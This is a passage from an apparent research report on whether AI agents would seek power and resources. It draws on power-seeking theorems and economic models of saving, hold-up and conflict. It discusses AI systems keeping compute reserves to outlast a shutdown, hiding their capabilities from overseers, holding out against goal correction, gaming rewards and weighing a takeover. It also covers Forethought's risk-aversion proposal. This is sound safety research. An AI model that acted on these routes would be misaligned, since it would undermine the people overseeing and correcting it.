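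Their "Bit Universe" is small enough to work through by hand. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may value them more in some regions than in others.

Suppose the agent cares only about a factory, with bits 0 0 0 1, and not about a garden, with bits 1 1 1 0. Using the factory alone, it can get at most two 1s, by burning one 0 and using the energy to change another. By burning three of the garden's bits, it can fill the factory with 1s. The agent also changes the garden if it values 1s there. If it values a 1 in the garden a fifth as much as a 1 in the factory, it still burns three of the garden's bits, starting with the 0. If it values a 1 in the garden twice as much, it burns one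 of the factory's 0s to change the garden's last 0 into a 1.

Each action in this model has a fixed result, so the agent strips the garden with no uncertainty about what will happen. The model also assumes that resources are general-purpose. Energy from the garden works in the factory, nothing in the pool decays, and holding resources never provokes anyone. If energy from the garden worked only in the garden, an agent that cared only about the factory would gain nothing by burning the garden's bits. The theorem therefore shows that an agent will collect resources it can use elsewhere, but not which real resources it can use this way.

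In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the result unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing about people will obviously not look after them. Thorstad also points out that designers choose the weights, and that resources would flow into the human region if they gave it a high weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a high weight helps only if the agent values the right things. The agent that cares most about the garden fills it with 1s, even if the gardeners liked it as it was. They think human preferences are so complicated that this kind of mismatch is likely. Thorstad answers that this claim does not follow from the theorems and needs its own argument. That seems right, because the model shows what happens if designers get the values wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they will.

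### Counting the goals that favour having options

The best-known theorems about power average over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A reward received one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the most that an agent with reward function R can expect to collect, starting from state s. The power of that state is

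(1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s already, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Apart from the discounting, this resembles Kreps's formula for the value of a menu, with an observer's list of possible goals in place of the diner's possible tastes.

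Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown, which it can never leave, and a room with two states that it can stay in or move between. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of ½. Each state in the room has a power of ⅔, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

An agent that can move straight to any of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1). A second option adds about 0.17, while a 101st adds about 0.0001. The gains would shrink more slowly if nearly all states were worthless and a few were very good. But having more power on average does not by itself mean that an agent wants options without limit.

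These averages depend on which goals the observer thinks are likely. If the observer is sure that the agent wants only to be off, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each set of rewards with its permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. Suppose a patient agent's rewards are 5, 3 and 0, and its three possible destinations are shutdown and the two states in the room. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six possible assignments, and the agent enters the room in the other four.

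The general theorem applies when the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling states can match everything the agent could do in the smaller region with something it could do in the larger. Then, for any rewards and any value of γ, at least as many permutations give more power to the larger region as give more power to the smaller. A similar result holds for which action is best if the agent can reach the two regions only by the two actions being compared. In one example, Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the permutations. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

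The averaging represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goals, not an agent's fear of a bad year. The agent in each of the six cases above knows what it wants, like the ten manufacturers who had each chosen a machine. In the four cases where it enters the room, it goes to the better state and stays there, so it does not keep its options open.

The theorem also does not prove that money or compute gives an agent more options. Whether they do depends on which states and moves the modeller includes. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can always move between two states in either direction in a single step, it has nearly the same power in both. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient manufacturer who could always swap a toy machine for cash, or cash for the machine, in one step would have almost as much power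 with the machine as with the cash. Cash gives the manufacturer much more power only if the swap is slow, risky or impossible, which is what makes the machine a specific asset. As Thorstad notes, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the counting itself. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the room, so most permutations favour going there. If the theorem predicts behaviour well, engineers can easily make AI systems harmless this way. If it predicts behaviour poorly because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states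 was also a poor way to predict that the agent would avoid shutdown.

A defender could reply that the states in a model should differ in ways that could matter for real goals. Few goals would depend much on whether someone counts 500 sheep or 501, but many would depend on whether a building is a working factory or a hospital. This reply protects the theorem from the Dreamland example, but it requires the observer to know something already about the goals that AI systems are likely to have in order to decide which states to count separately.

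### Wider choices and better odds

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches are choices and others are chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. The model does not assume that the agent collects rewards step by step. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a list of probabilities a lottery. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it could still bring about, including any it could get by choosing between plans at random. The agent has more power if this set is larger.

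Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random and assumes that swapping the utilities of different outcomes does not change how likely the function is, that the observer cannot rule out any range of functions, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something.

One set of lotteries is clearly larger than another if it contains everything in the other set and more. Suppose one ticket office sells tickets to Paris and Rome, while another sells tickets to Paris, Rome and Oslo at the same prices. A traveller who likes Oslo best goes to the second office. A traveller who prefers Paris or Rome could use either office, and chooses by tossing a coin. If each city is equally likely to be the favourite, two thirds of travellers choose the second office.

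Under Tarsney's Proposition 1, a random agent is always more likely, though not certain, to choose the position with the larger set in this sense. The agent can never do worse with the larger set, because it contains everything in the smaller one. For any lottery found only in the larger set, a geometrical theorem guarantees that some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and the agent has a positive probability of having one of these functions.

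Proposition 2 concerns a stronger kind of power, which Tarsney calls interiority, where the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose an agent with a small budget can give any one of three outcomes a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. With a larger budget, it can give any one of them a 70% chance, leaving 15% for each of the others. An agent with any preference among the outcomes will choose the larger budget, because it can take whatever lottery it would have picked with the small budget and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

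Gallow points out that some claims about power are true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the propositions also show that agents may give something up for power or take risks to get it. If the agent in the budget example wants one outcome and is equally unhappy with the other two, it would accept up to a 14% risk of a guaranteed bad outcome to get the larger budget. An agent happy with two of the three outcomes would accept a risk of only about 6%.

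Money, energy and compute might give an agent this stronger kind of power, but Tarsney warns that treating them this way involves "quite a bit of idealization". To qualify, a resource must improve the agent's prospects for every possible goal, and a fortune might make it slightly harder for someone to live unnoticed. The propositions prove that an agent would want a resource that meets this condition, but not that any real resource meets it.

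In most real choices, each position offers something that the other lacks. Tarsney can compare some such positions by relabelling outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues relabel states, but Proposition 5 shows that no such ranking can cover every case. Suppose a company will send an employee to one of three cities. Under one arrangement, the employee can rule out one city, and the company tosses a coin between the other two. Under another, the employee can name a favourite, which gets a 60% chance, while the others get 20% each.

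| Chance of a city the employee likes | Rule out one city | Name a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Employee likes two of the three | 100% | 80% |
| Employee likes only one | 50% | 60% |

It is impossible to tell which arrangement the employee would prefer without knowing whether they are easy or hard to please. The same problem arises when an agent chooses between money and specialised tools. An agent content with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, and a cash reserve is good for that. An agent that cares only about a rare, excellent outcome may do better with a specialised machine that gives it the best chance of achieving that outcome.

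### Planning for what might go wrong

Levinstein and Rushing start from the agent's own uncertainty about the future, which none of the theorems above requires. They describe goal-robust power, which the traveller with taxi money had; goal-agnostic power, which is usefulness for many possible goals; and resource control power, which is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. This last kind includes control of the Earth's iron but not of one of Jupiter's moons.

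In one version of the argument, an agent with a distant goal is like a chess player in the opening. Near the end of a game, a player can often work out the moves that lead to checkmate. In the opening there are too many possibilities, so good players take control of the centre of the board, which helps whatever the opponent does. A capable AI system with a distant goal would similarly try to put itself in a strong position. An agent with an easily reached goal, such as someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home, has no need to do this.

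Levinstein and Rushing doubt that a strong position must involve control over the resources people need. An AI system that wants to calculate π will need computers for a long time, but it might be safer with a healthy economy that keeps making chips, invents better ones and repairs itself after disasters than if it tried to seize every chip factory. A system that started with no money or body might find it easier to trade with people than to fight them. Pursuing resources can also take too much time away from a goal. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich.

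A defender of the argument for resources could reasonably reply that the traveller's taxi money is itself a general-purpose resource, and that an agent that cannot foresee what will go wrong will often want something like it. But the need for a fare doesn't by itself explain why the traveller would buy the taxi company. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI system might go that far if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed huge amounts of a raw material that people also need. It could also harm people as a side effect of something else, as people harm animals when they develop land. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

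### Random desires with no special interest in resources

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's desires are random, and asks what it would then tend to choose. Given any two particular plans, the system is equally likely to prefer either, because each set of desires that favours one plan has an equally likely counterpart that favours the other. With three or more plans, however, Gallow finds that some are more likely than others to be the system's first choice.

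The system is biased towards plans that leave less to chance. Suppose it can have one prize for certain, toss a coin between two other prizes, or toss a coin between another two. If its desires for the five prizes are independent and follow the same normal distribution, it picks the certain prize about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time. The value of a coin toss is the average of two desires, so it tends to fall in the middle, while the certain prize is more often the best or worst option.

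This bias appears only when an observer counts up the desires the system might have. The system itself does not dislike uncertainty, so the bias is not risk aversion. The bias also does not clearly favour acquiring resources. Gallow thinks acquiring new technology or greater intelligence may leave more to chance, because the system cannot predict what it will do afterwards. Money held for no definite purpose could have the same drawback.

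Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that lead to further choices. If a system can take today's prize or wait for one of four others on later days, it will wait 80% of the time, because today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite. Keeping cash until after the toy fair fits this pattern. But this bias doesn't always favour safety. A system might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, leads to the same choice again. Most of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so a system that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

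A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that individual plans are the wrong thing to compare. Suppose an agent can either make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first move improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. A particular plan of each kind may be equally likely to suit the agent's desires, but the best plan for almost any desire could still begin with improving the technology.

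A smaller example shows that the disagreement depends on what the agent's desires are about. An agent has ten moves to turn a dial that starts at 0. Each move turns the dial up by 1, turns it down by 1 or leaves it where it is. The agent can use its first move to upgrade the dial instead, which makes each later step 10. If it wants the dial as close as possible to a random point between −100 and 100, upgrading gets it closer for about 85% of targets. Suppose instead that it has independent random desires about every complete sequence of moves, and doesn't care about the final position as such. Upgrading is then one of four possible first moves, each followed by the same number of sequences, so the agent upgrades 25% of the time.

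Gallow defends including desires about how an outcome is reached, since a system that loves calculating π might not want to take time off to gather resources. That is fair, but most goals people give machines are about results, and for those the commenter has the better argument. Gallow replied to the original example that better technology opens up more plans but also makes their results less predictable, and did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter answered that a model can hold both the number of plans and their predictability fixed and still give the upgraded agent more control over the outcome.

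### Could the system easily have wanted something else?

Thorstad doubts that random or permuted goals reveal much about a trained system. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her, and might value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values. If blackmail and murder were added as options, most permutations would favour a crime, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit one, because Thorstad's values came from learning and experience and depended little on the number of bad options.

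Turner and colleagues say that their theorems still apply when an observer knows the agent's reward function. In that case, however, the theorems describe what most permutations of the function would favour. This is a serious problem for reading them as forecasts, because the agent acts on the function it has.

The best reply is that the random goals represent ignorance about what goals a system will have. Tarsney does not claim that training produces goals at random. If many goals would lead a system to seek power, developers need good evidence that training has removed the tendency, and they may not have it before they first use the system. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent system would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The reply becomes weaker as people learn more about how training shapes goals.

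Thorstad also argues that ordinary training mistakes are too small to support predictions of catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning it had goals people did not want it to have, but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would need to care far too little about people losing control, or so much about some other goal that it outweighed everything else.

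There are many examples of goals going wrong in simple systems. Designers rewarded one agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad thinks more capable systems are less likely to make such mistakes. To test this, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

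That answer is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weak evidence of what a powerful system would do in pursuit of its own goal. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, an agent could understand why the gardeners love their garden and still burn it, because its actions depend on how much it values the garden.

How far a system would go to gain power also depends on how much it could get. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no position is better, and coming close would be nearly as good. A system with a real chance of such control might therefore accept large sacrifices and risks to get it, unless it expected to do very well anyway. In a world more like today's, with many strong rivals, seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things, such as a quiet life.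 An agent in that world might want somewhat more power but be unwilling to accept the risks and sacrifices of seeking much more.

One person's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but would give way to anyone who asked for something else. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. If they wanted different toppings and would not give way, one friend could get more control over the order only if the others had less.

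## What uncertainty adds to the case for resource acquisition

Most of the arguments in the last section apply equally to an AI system that knows exactly what will happen. We can see what an agent's own uncertainty adds by taking a system that already wants some compute and making it unsure how much it will need.

### How much compute should the agent buy?

In an example made up for this report, a risk-neutral AI agent has one project, worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Success takes 10 units of compute, which the agent must buy before it starts, and leftover compute is worthless. The agent buys 10 units at any price below 10 a unit.

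Now suppose the project needs either 5 units or 15, with equal odds. The average is still 10, but buying 10 no longer makes sense, because that is too much in one case and too little in the other. With 5 units the agent succeeds half the time, and with 15 it always succeeds. At a price of p, these two purchases are worth

50 − 5p and 100 − 15p.

Buying 15 units is better than buying 5 if the price p is below 5. At a price of 4, buying 15 units earns 40, while buying 5 earns 30 on average. At a price of 8, buying 15 units loses 20, while buying 5 earns 10 on average. The same uncertainty therefore raises the purchase from 10 units to 15 when compute costs less than 5 per unit, and lowers it from 10 to 5 when the price is between 5 and 10.

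The case for acquiring resources also depends on how a goal's value changes with progress towards it. Suppose a project's value is proportional to how much of it is finished, so a half-finished project is worth half as much as a finished one.

| Price per unit | Needs 10 for certain | Needs 5 or 15, all or nothing | Needs 5 or 15, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
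| 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

At a price of 4, the extra ten units cost 40. If the project is all or nothing, they raise the chance of success from 50% to 100%, which is worth 50. If partial completion earns partial credit, 5 units already complete a third of the larger project, so the extra ten add only about 33.

So far the agent has had to buy in advance. If it can find out how much it needs and then buy at the same price, a stockpile brings no benefit. At a price of 4, waiting earns 60 on average, compared with 40 from buying 15 units at the start. Buying the first 5 units early does no harm, since the agent will need them either way. At a price of 8, the agent should wait and then give up if it needs 15. That earns 30 on average, more than the 20 it would earn if it were certain of needing 10.

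The agent has a reason to stockpile only if it expects worse access later. When compute costs 4, the agent should buy the extra ten units early if it expects the price to more than double, or if it sees more than a two-thirds chance of finding no seller later. At a price of 2, a 25% chance of finding no seller is enough. In the GPU shortage of early 2026, H100 rental prices rose by 38% in five months, too little to justify the stockpile. But half of the providers that SemiAnalysis approached had sold out, and a 50% chance of finding no seller would have justified the stockpile at a price of 2, though not at 4.

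### What an AI agent would have to be like

Economists built their models for people and firms, so the conditions below are inferences from those models, not published findings about AI.

The argument from prudence applies to an agent that can carry resources forward, faces a risk to what it will have later, and has convex marginal value, as the logarithmic and CARA savers did. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and gets the same number from every unit of resources, has constant marginal value. It may save everything because the return is high, but risk to its income gives it no extra reason to save. A system that starts each task with a fresh allowance of compute, and cannot keep any of it, has no way to save. Even a prudent system may want only a fixed extra amount however rich it is, as the CARA saver did.

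A borrowing limit matters if the agent might need more than it has and doubts that anyone will provide it. A system whose developer reliably supplies whatever a task requires needs no reserve, like the saver with a dependable bank. If the developer might refuse, the system has a reason to hold back some compute if it can. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages. A system without those rights cannot take out a loan, which is a reason to save, but it also has no secure place to keep a reserve. It is more like Marshall's peasants, who saw little point in saving what a stronger neighbour could take.

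In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the law create companies that people own and AI systems run. They argue that the AI systems running such a company would obey the law for fear of losing its assets, above all its compute. But the company would have the same reasons as any other firm to keep cash for a bad year, so giving AI systems property in this way would also give them more reason to accumulate resources.

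The safety and liquidity of money affect which assets an agent holds, not the total amount. An agent will prefer money if it does not know when it will need to pay, or for what, and if converting its other assets would be slow or expensive. For an agent that will only need compute, a prepaid contract with a reliable supplier is safer than cash.

Flexibility is valuable only to an agent that expects to learn something useful and could not easily reverse an early commitment. An agent with a fixed goal can learn about the world, but unlike Kreps's diner, it has nothing to learn about its own tastes. Developers could also build a system that is unsure what its goal should be. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that a system that has to estimate its goal from evidence may value human input. Such a system might keep its resources uncommitted while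 it learns, but it would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the people it can learn from.

Hold-up requires a specific investment, a partner who is hard to replace, and a contract that leaves the partner free to change the terms. Current AI models respond to this danger very much as theory predicts. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play buyers and sellers. In the basic version, a seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but made it no more useful to anyone else. With no contract, the buyer could then offer almost nothing for it.

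Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games in which the buyer could either pay a fixed $15,000 or walk away. They never adapted it in the 864 games in which the buyer could name its own price, even when the contract also gave the buyer an option to pay $15,000. People were much more trusting in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, investing in 41.5% of pairs with no contract and in 67.2% when the buyer had an option but could ignore it and make another offer.

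The prompts told the AI agents to maximise profit, but the sellers behaved the same way in a second experiment without that instruction. When Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would pay the fixed price for an unadapted product too, no seller adapted, so the sellers weren't simply adapting whenever a contract promised to cover the cost. This is good evidence that models can recognise hold-up and avoid it. But the sellers avoided it by refusing to specialise, and they had no way in the game to gain control over the buyer.

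### Depending on a developer

An AI system may rely on one developer for its computers, electricity, repairs and permission to keep running. Its position then resembles that of a manufacturer whose machine suits only one customer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield develop the comparison by treating an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, as a kind of contract.

Reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons that contracts do. Nobody can foresee every situation, and careful drafting is expensive. Courts cannot verify some of the things the parties care about, and engineers do not know how to train a system to pursue some of the things people value. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Someone has to decide what happens when such a gap appears, and the developer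 usually keeps that right, along with the power to shut the system down.

Suppose a system has spent a year preparing a project that can run only in its developer's data centre. If the developer then closes the data centre or redirects the system, the year's work is lost. A system that expected this could respond in the same ways as the manufacturer. It could stay general by choosing projects it could finish elsewhere, or try to gain control of the data centre.

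The hold-up that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe can also be reversed, with the AI system holding up the developer. A developer who discovers that the original goal was wrong may want to replace it. Employers who want to change a contract often have to pay the worker to give up the old one, and a powerful AI system might likewise refuse to change until the developer "bought out" its old goal. Money or compute would help such a system hold out for better terms. Because the first reward function also sets the terms of the bargain, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing it with a later change in mind. They call their ideas about such strategic systems speculative.

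The comparison with hold-up fails in several ways. A manufacturer has its own interests before it meets the buyer, while a developer chooses the goal that the AI system is supposed to have. If training works, the system shares the developer's goal, so the two have no conflict. A manufacturer can also turn down a bad deal, but an AI system seldom chooses who trains it or where it runs, so fear of hold-up can seldom distort those choices.

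The stakes also differ. A buyer who forces down a price takes part of the manufacturer's quasi-rent, and the manufacturer still wants money afterwards. When a developer changes a system's goal, the loss may be total by the standard of the old goal, but the system no longer uses that standard after the change. A system could therefore resist beforehand more strongly than any supplier would, or not resist at all if keeping its goal is not something it values.

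In the property-rights theory, a common solution is to sell the firm to the agent who runs it. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent for AI is to give the system the full set of human values that the task is meant to serve, rather than shares.

Some recent models of hold-up in AI markets are about people and companies, not AI systems. *Delegation Rights* (2026) studies bargaining between a user, a company that provides an AI agent, and an online platform. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, studies software developers who build AI agents on a platform that can later change its fees. A right to take their work elsewhere protects the developers' investment. The same right would protect an AI system from its developer, but it would also let the system leave when its developer wanted to correct it.

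### What acquisition costs besides money

In the compute example, the agent paid only the purchase price. Acquiring resources in practice also takes time, may attract attention, and can turn other people into enemies. A few changes to that example show how each of these drawbacks can reverse the effect of uncertainty.

The time it takes to gather resources can reduce how many the agent buys. At a price of 2, the agent unsure of its needs bought 15 units. If gathering each unit delays the project enough to cut the value of success by 3, buying 15 units leaves the agent with 25, while buying 5 leaves it with 32.5 on average. The agent therefore buys 5, although it would still buy 10 if it were certain of needing 10.

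Detection works differently, because a small purchase may go unnoticed. Suppose instead that people investigate any purchase above 10 units and may stop the project. At a price of 2 with no delay, the agent should buy only 5 units if the chance of being stopped is above 30%.

An AI system might also hide what it is doing. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable systems are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, including those that share human goals. A rule against holding a lot of compute could similarly lead the systems that hold it to hide it.

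The threat of retaliation deters an agent only if the agent can avoid retaliation by behaving well. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people can trust an AI system or strike first, and the system can cooperate or fight. If the system expects an attack whatever it does, it has more incentive to fight. If that incentive is large enough, the only stable outcome is that both sides attack.

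Taking resources by force can also destroy their source. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI system that is too strong for people to punish, doesn't care about them, and wants the zinc they produce. It can take everything now, after which people produce much less, or it can take a smaller share every year. Suppose seizing everything yields 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, while the smaller share yields 30 every year. Taking the smaller share is better for the system if it values next year's zinc at more than about 78% of this year's.

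Patience therefore makes this system take less, even though it helps a saver's wealth grow without limit. In Thompson's models, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI system is impatient and people can neither punish it nor flee to a rival. But a patient system is still what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat", which takes part of what people make and gives nothing back. The prospect of losing people's cooperation limits how much it takes, but people have no say in the amount.

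This restraint also depends on people producing something the system wants. Mohseni works out how much dependence is enough. Suppose an AI system would lose 30% of its output without people, and people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A bargain can then leave both sides better off, even if the system does not care about people. If the system would lose only 10%, no such bargain exists. People might still get their 20%, but only if they could make conflict damaging enough to the system. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that dependence will fall as AI becomes more capable.

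### From a reserve to control over people

An agent preparing for a limited need has reason to keep only a limited reserve. In the compute example, uncertainty never raised the agent's purchase above 15 units, because a sixteenth would have been useless in every case. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but points out that most people find world domination unappealing. Controlling people is a different plan from keeping a larger reserve, and it has its own drawbacks and risks.

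An agent worried about an unpredictable future may not want control. If the π-calculating system that Levinstein and Rushing describe had to plan for possible disasters or hostile rivals, its most reliable plan might be to scatter hardy microbes that calculate π across the galaxy instead of turning everything nearby into computers.

A modest reserve can still matter for safety. If people plan to stop a system by cutting off its compute, a month's reserve lets it keep running for another month. Finding a second supplier has a similar effect. In Mohseni's model, people who compete to supply an AI system have no leverage over it, however much it needs what they sell, and only someone who controls a bottleneck does. A system could therefore weaken people's control over it through ordinary precautions against hold-up, without taking anything from them.

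An agent that wants a reserve needs a further reason to control people. One possible reason is a goal that can always use more resources, combined with enough patience to keep accumulating them. At first the agent would only save, but eventually it may want the land and energy that people use. Mohseni points out that it could get these without fighting, by outbidding people and leaving them worse off than before.

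Rivals can also remove the upper limit on a reserve. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to whichever of two agents has more compute. If one has 15 units, the other needs 16, and the first then needs 17. At a price of 4 per unit, each could buy up to 24 units and still profit from winning, even if using the prize took no compute. If the rivals are people, or AI systems that people might build, the cheapest way to stay ahead may be to stop them from acquiring more.

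Conflict can also have thresholds. An AI system gains nothing by trying to defeat its opponents with slightly too little compute, but might win everything with slightly more. The last few units needed to reach the threshold are then worth far more than the first few, and the system may seek a great deal of compute if it can reach the threshold and very little if it can't.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how the expected value of cooperating compares with the values of successful and failed aggression. Suppose success is worth 100, failure −60 and cooperation 40. A risk-neutral system should attack if its chance of success is above 62.5%. If its goal is so easy to satisfy that cooperation is worth 95, the chance must be above about 97%. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes the opposite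 extreme, a system that values resources in proportion to their quantity and gets nothing if it fails. With a 50% chance of taking over the universe, that system would cooperate only in return for more than half of it.

Only the average chance of success matters to such a system, so being unsure of the exact chance makes no difference. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent with unknown goals is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

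Uncertainty about other people's strength and intentions links a reserve to control more strongly than uncertainty about how much compute a task will take. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AI systems would be especially likely to misjudge each other, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. An AI system that overestimates its strength may reject a settlement that would have been better for both sides than conflict.

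Even perfect information may not prevent a conflict if neither side can make a binding promise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of two countries that agree to draw lots for a holy site, though the loser would have no reason to hand it over. People dealing with an AI system that is growing stronger face a similar problem. The system may promise to keep treating them well, but it will have less reason to keep that promise once they can no longer stop it. In Mohseni's model, people may therefore halt its development even when both sides would gain from continuing. A system that expected this would have a reason to seek control while it still could. Both sides would do better if the system could commit itself in advance, but the commitment would have to hold even if the system could later outthink whoever enforced it.

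## Shaping and measuring AI systems' attitudes to resources

An AI system would find it easier to keep a promise not to take control if it had little to gain from control. In a proposal that the research group Forethought published in June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest limiting that gain by training AI systems to have sharply diminishing marginal utility in money, compute and other resources. A system that ended up with the wrong goals might then prefer a small, dependable payment to a gamble on taking over.

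### A $394 offer

Forethought recommends aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over wealth. Wealth means what the system owns plus the present value of the payments it expects, and the utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows. A system with this function would swap a 50% chance of $100 for about $38.

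Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring practically unlimited resources, and failure would leave it with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. People offer to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought gives the figure as $394. If the system discounts future payments by 10% a year, that is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would demand 98% of everything it could win.

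The necessary offer depends heavily on trust.

| Chance that people pay | Smallest offer that works |
|---|---|
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | None |

The method therefore fails with a system that is more confident that it can rebel successfully than that it will be paid. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker systems to come first and hopes to buy useful work from them, including research on aligning their successors. If a task would lower the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral system would want almost 2% of the universe as payment, while the CARA system would want $1.99.

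A system can also be too cautious. The system in the example would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10, but with α above about 0.07, it would steal the $10. There is more room to lower α. With α 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for a very capable worker.

### Paying in general-purpose resources

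Developers who want to pay an AI system may not know what it wants, so Forethought suggests paying in money or compute and making the payment as flexible as is safe. The outsider faced the same problem with the ten manufacturers, who each wanted a different machine but would all have accepted $100,000. But flexible resources are also more dangerous in the wrong hands, so people would have to vet what the system bought. Keeping payments small would limit the damage if the vetting failed.

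Paying in points that have no use outside training would be cheaper, but a system might learn to be cautious about points while remaining willing to gamble for real resources. Suppose it values every paperclip equally, knows that each extra dollar buys the same number of paperclips, and acts sensibly on what it knows. It must then be risk-neutral about dollars, so training it to be risk-averse about them has to change its goals, its beliefs or its good sense. Forethought conjectures that the goals would change, because a confused system would do badly in the rest of its training. The system might instead just learn how to answer questions about gambles.

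Forethought considers the danger that a system would save its pay and gradually take over. It gives three main responses. The payments would be tiny compared with the power AI systems are likely to have anyway if they run companies and advise governments. People could shut down a system that used its money suspiciously. And a very risk-averse system would avoid risky investments, so its wealth would grow slowly.

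Forethought also concedes that it might be better if AI systems did not care about resources at all. But such systems would probably be hard to create because of instrumental convergence, and many training tasks reward acquiring resources. Forethought therefore prefers to shape the desire for resources rather than try to remove it.

### How much would a CARA system save?

Someone who avoids risky investments can still save cash. The calculations below are new and apply the two-period saving model to Forethought's utility function.

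CARA has a convenient property when an agent chooses between gambles. Suppose the agent's wealth also depends on an independent background risk, B. The expected value of e^(−α(X + B)) for a gamble X is

E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αB)].

The second factor is the same for every gamble, so it cannot change which one the agent prefers. This makes CARA easy to train, because a developer can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the system owns or expects to earn.

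Saving is different because the risk affects only one of the two years. Let the agent have A to spend this year and an average of B̄ next year, with no interest, and let y be the risky part of next year's income. If it saves s, its total utility is a constant minus

e^(−α(A − s)) + E[e^(−αy)] × e^(−α(B̄ + s)).

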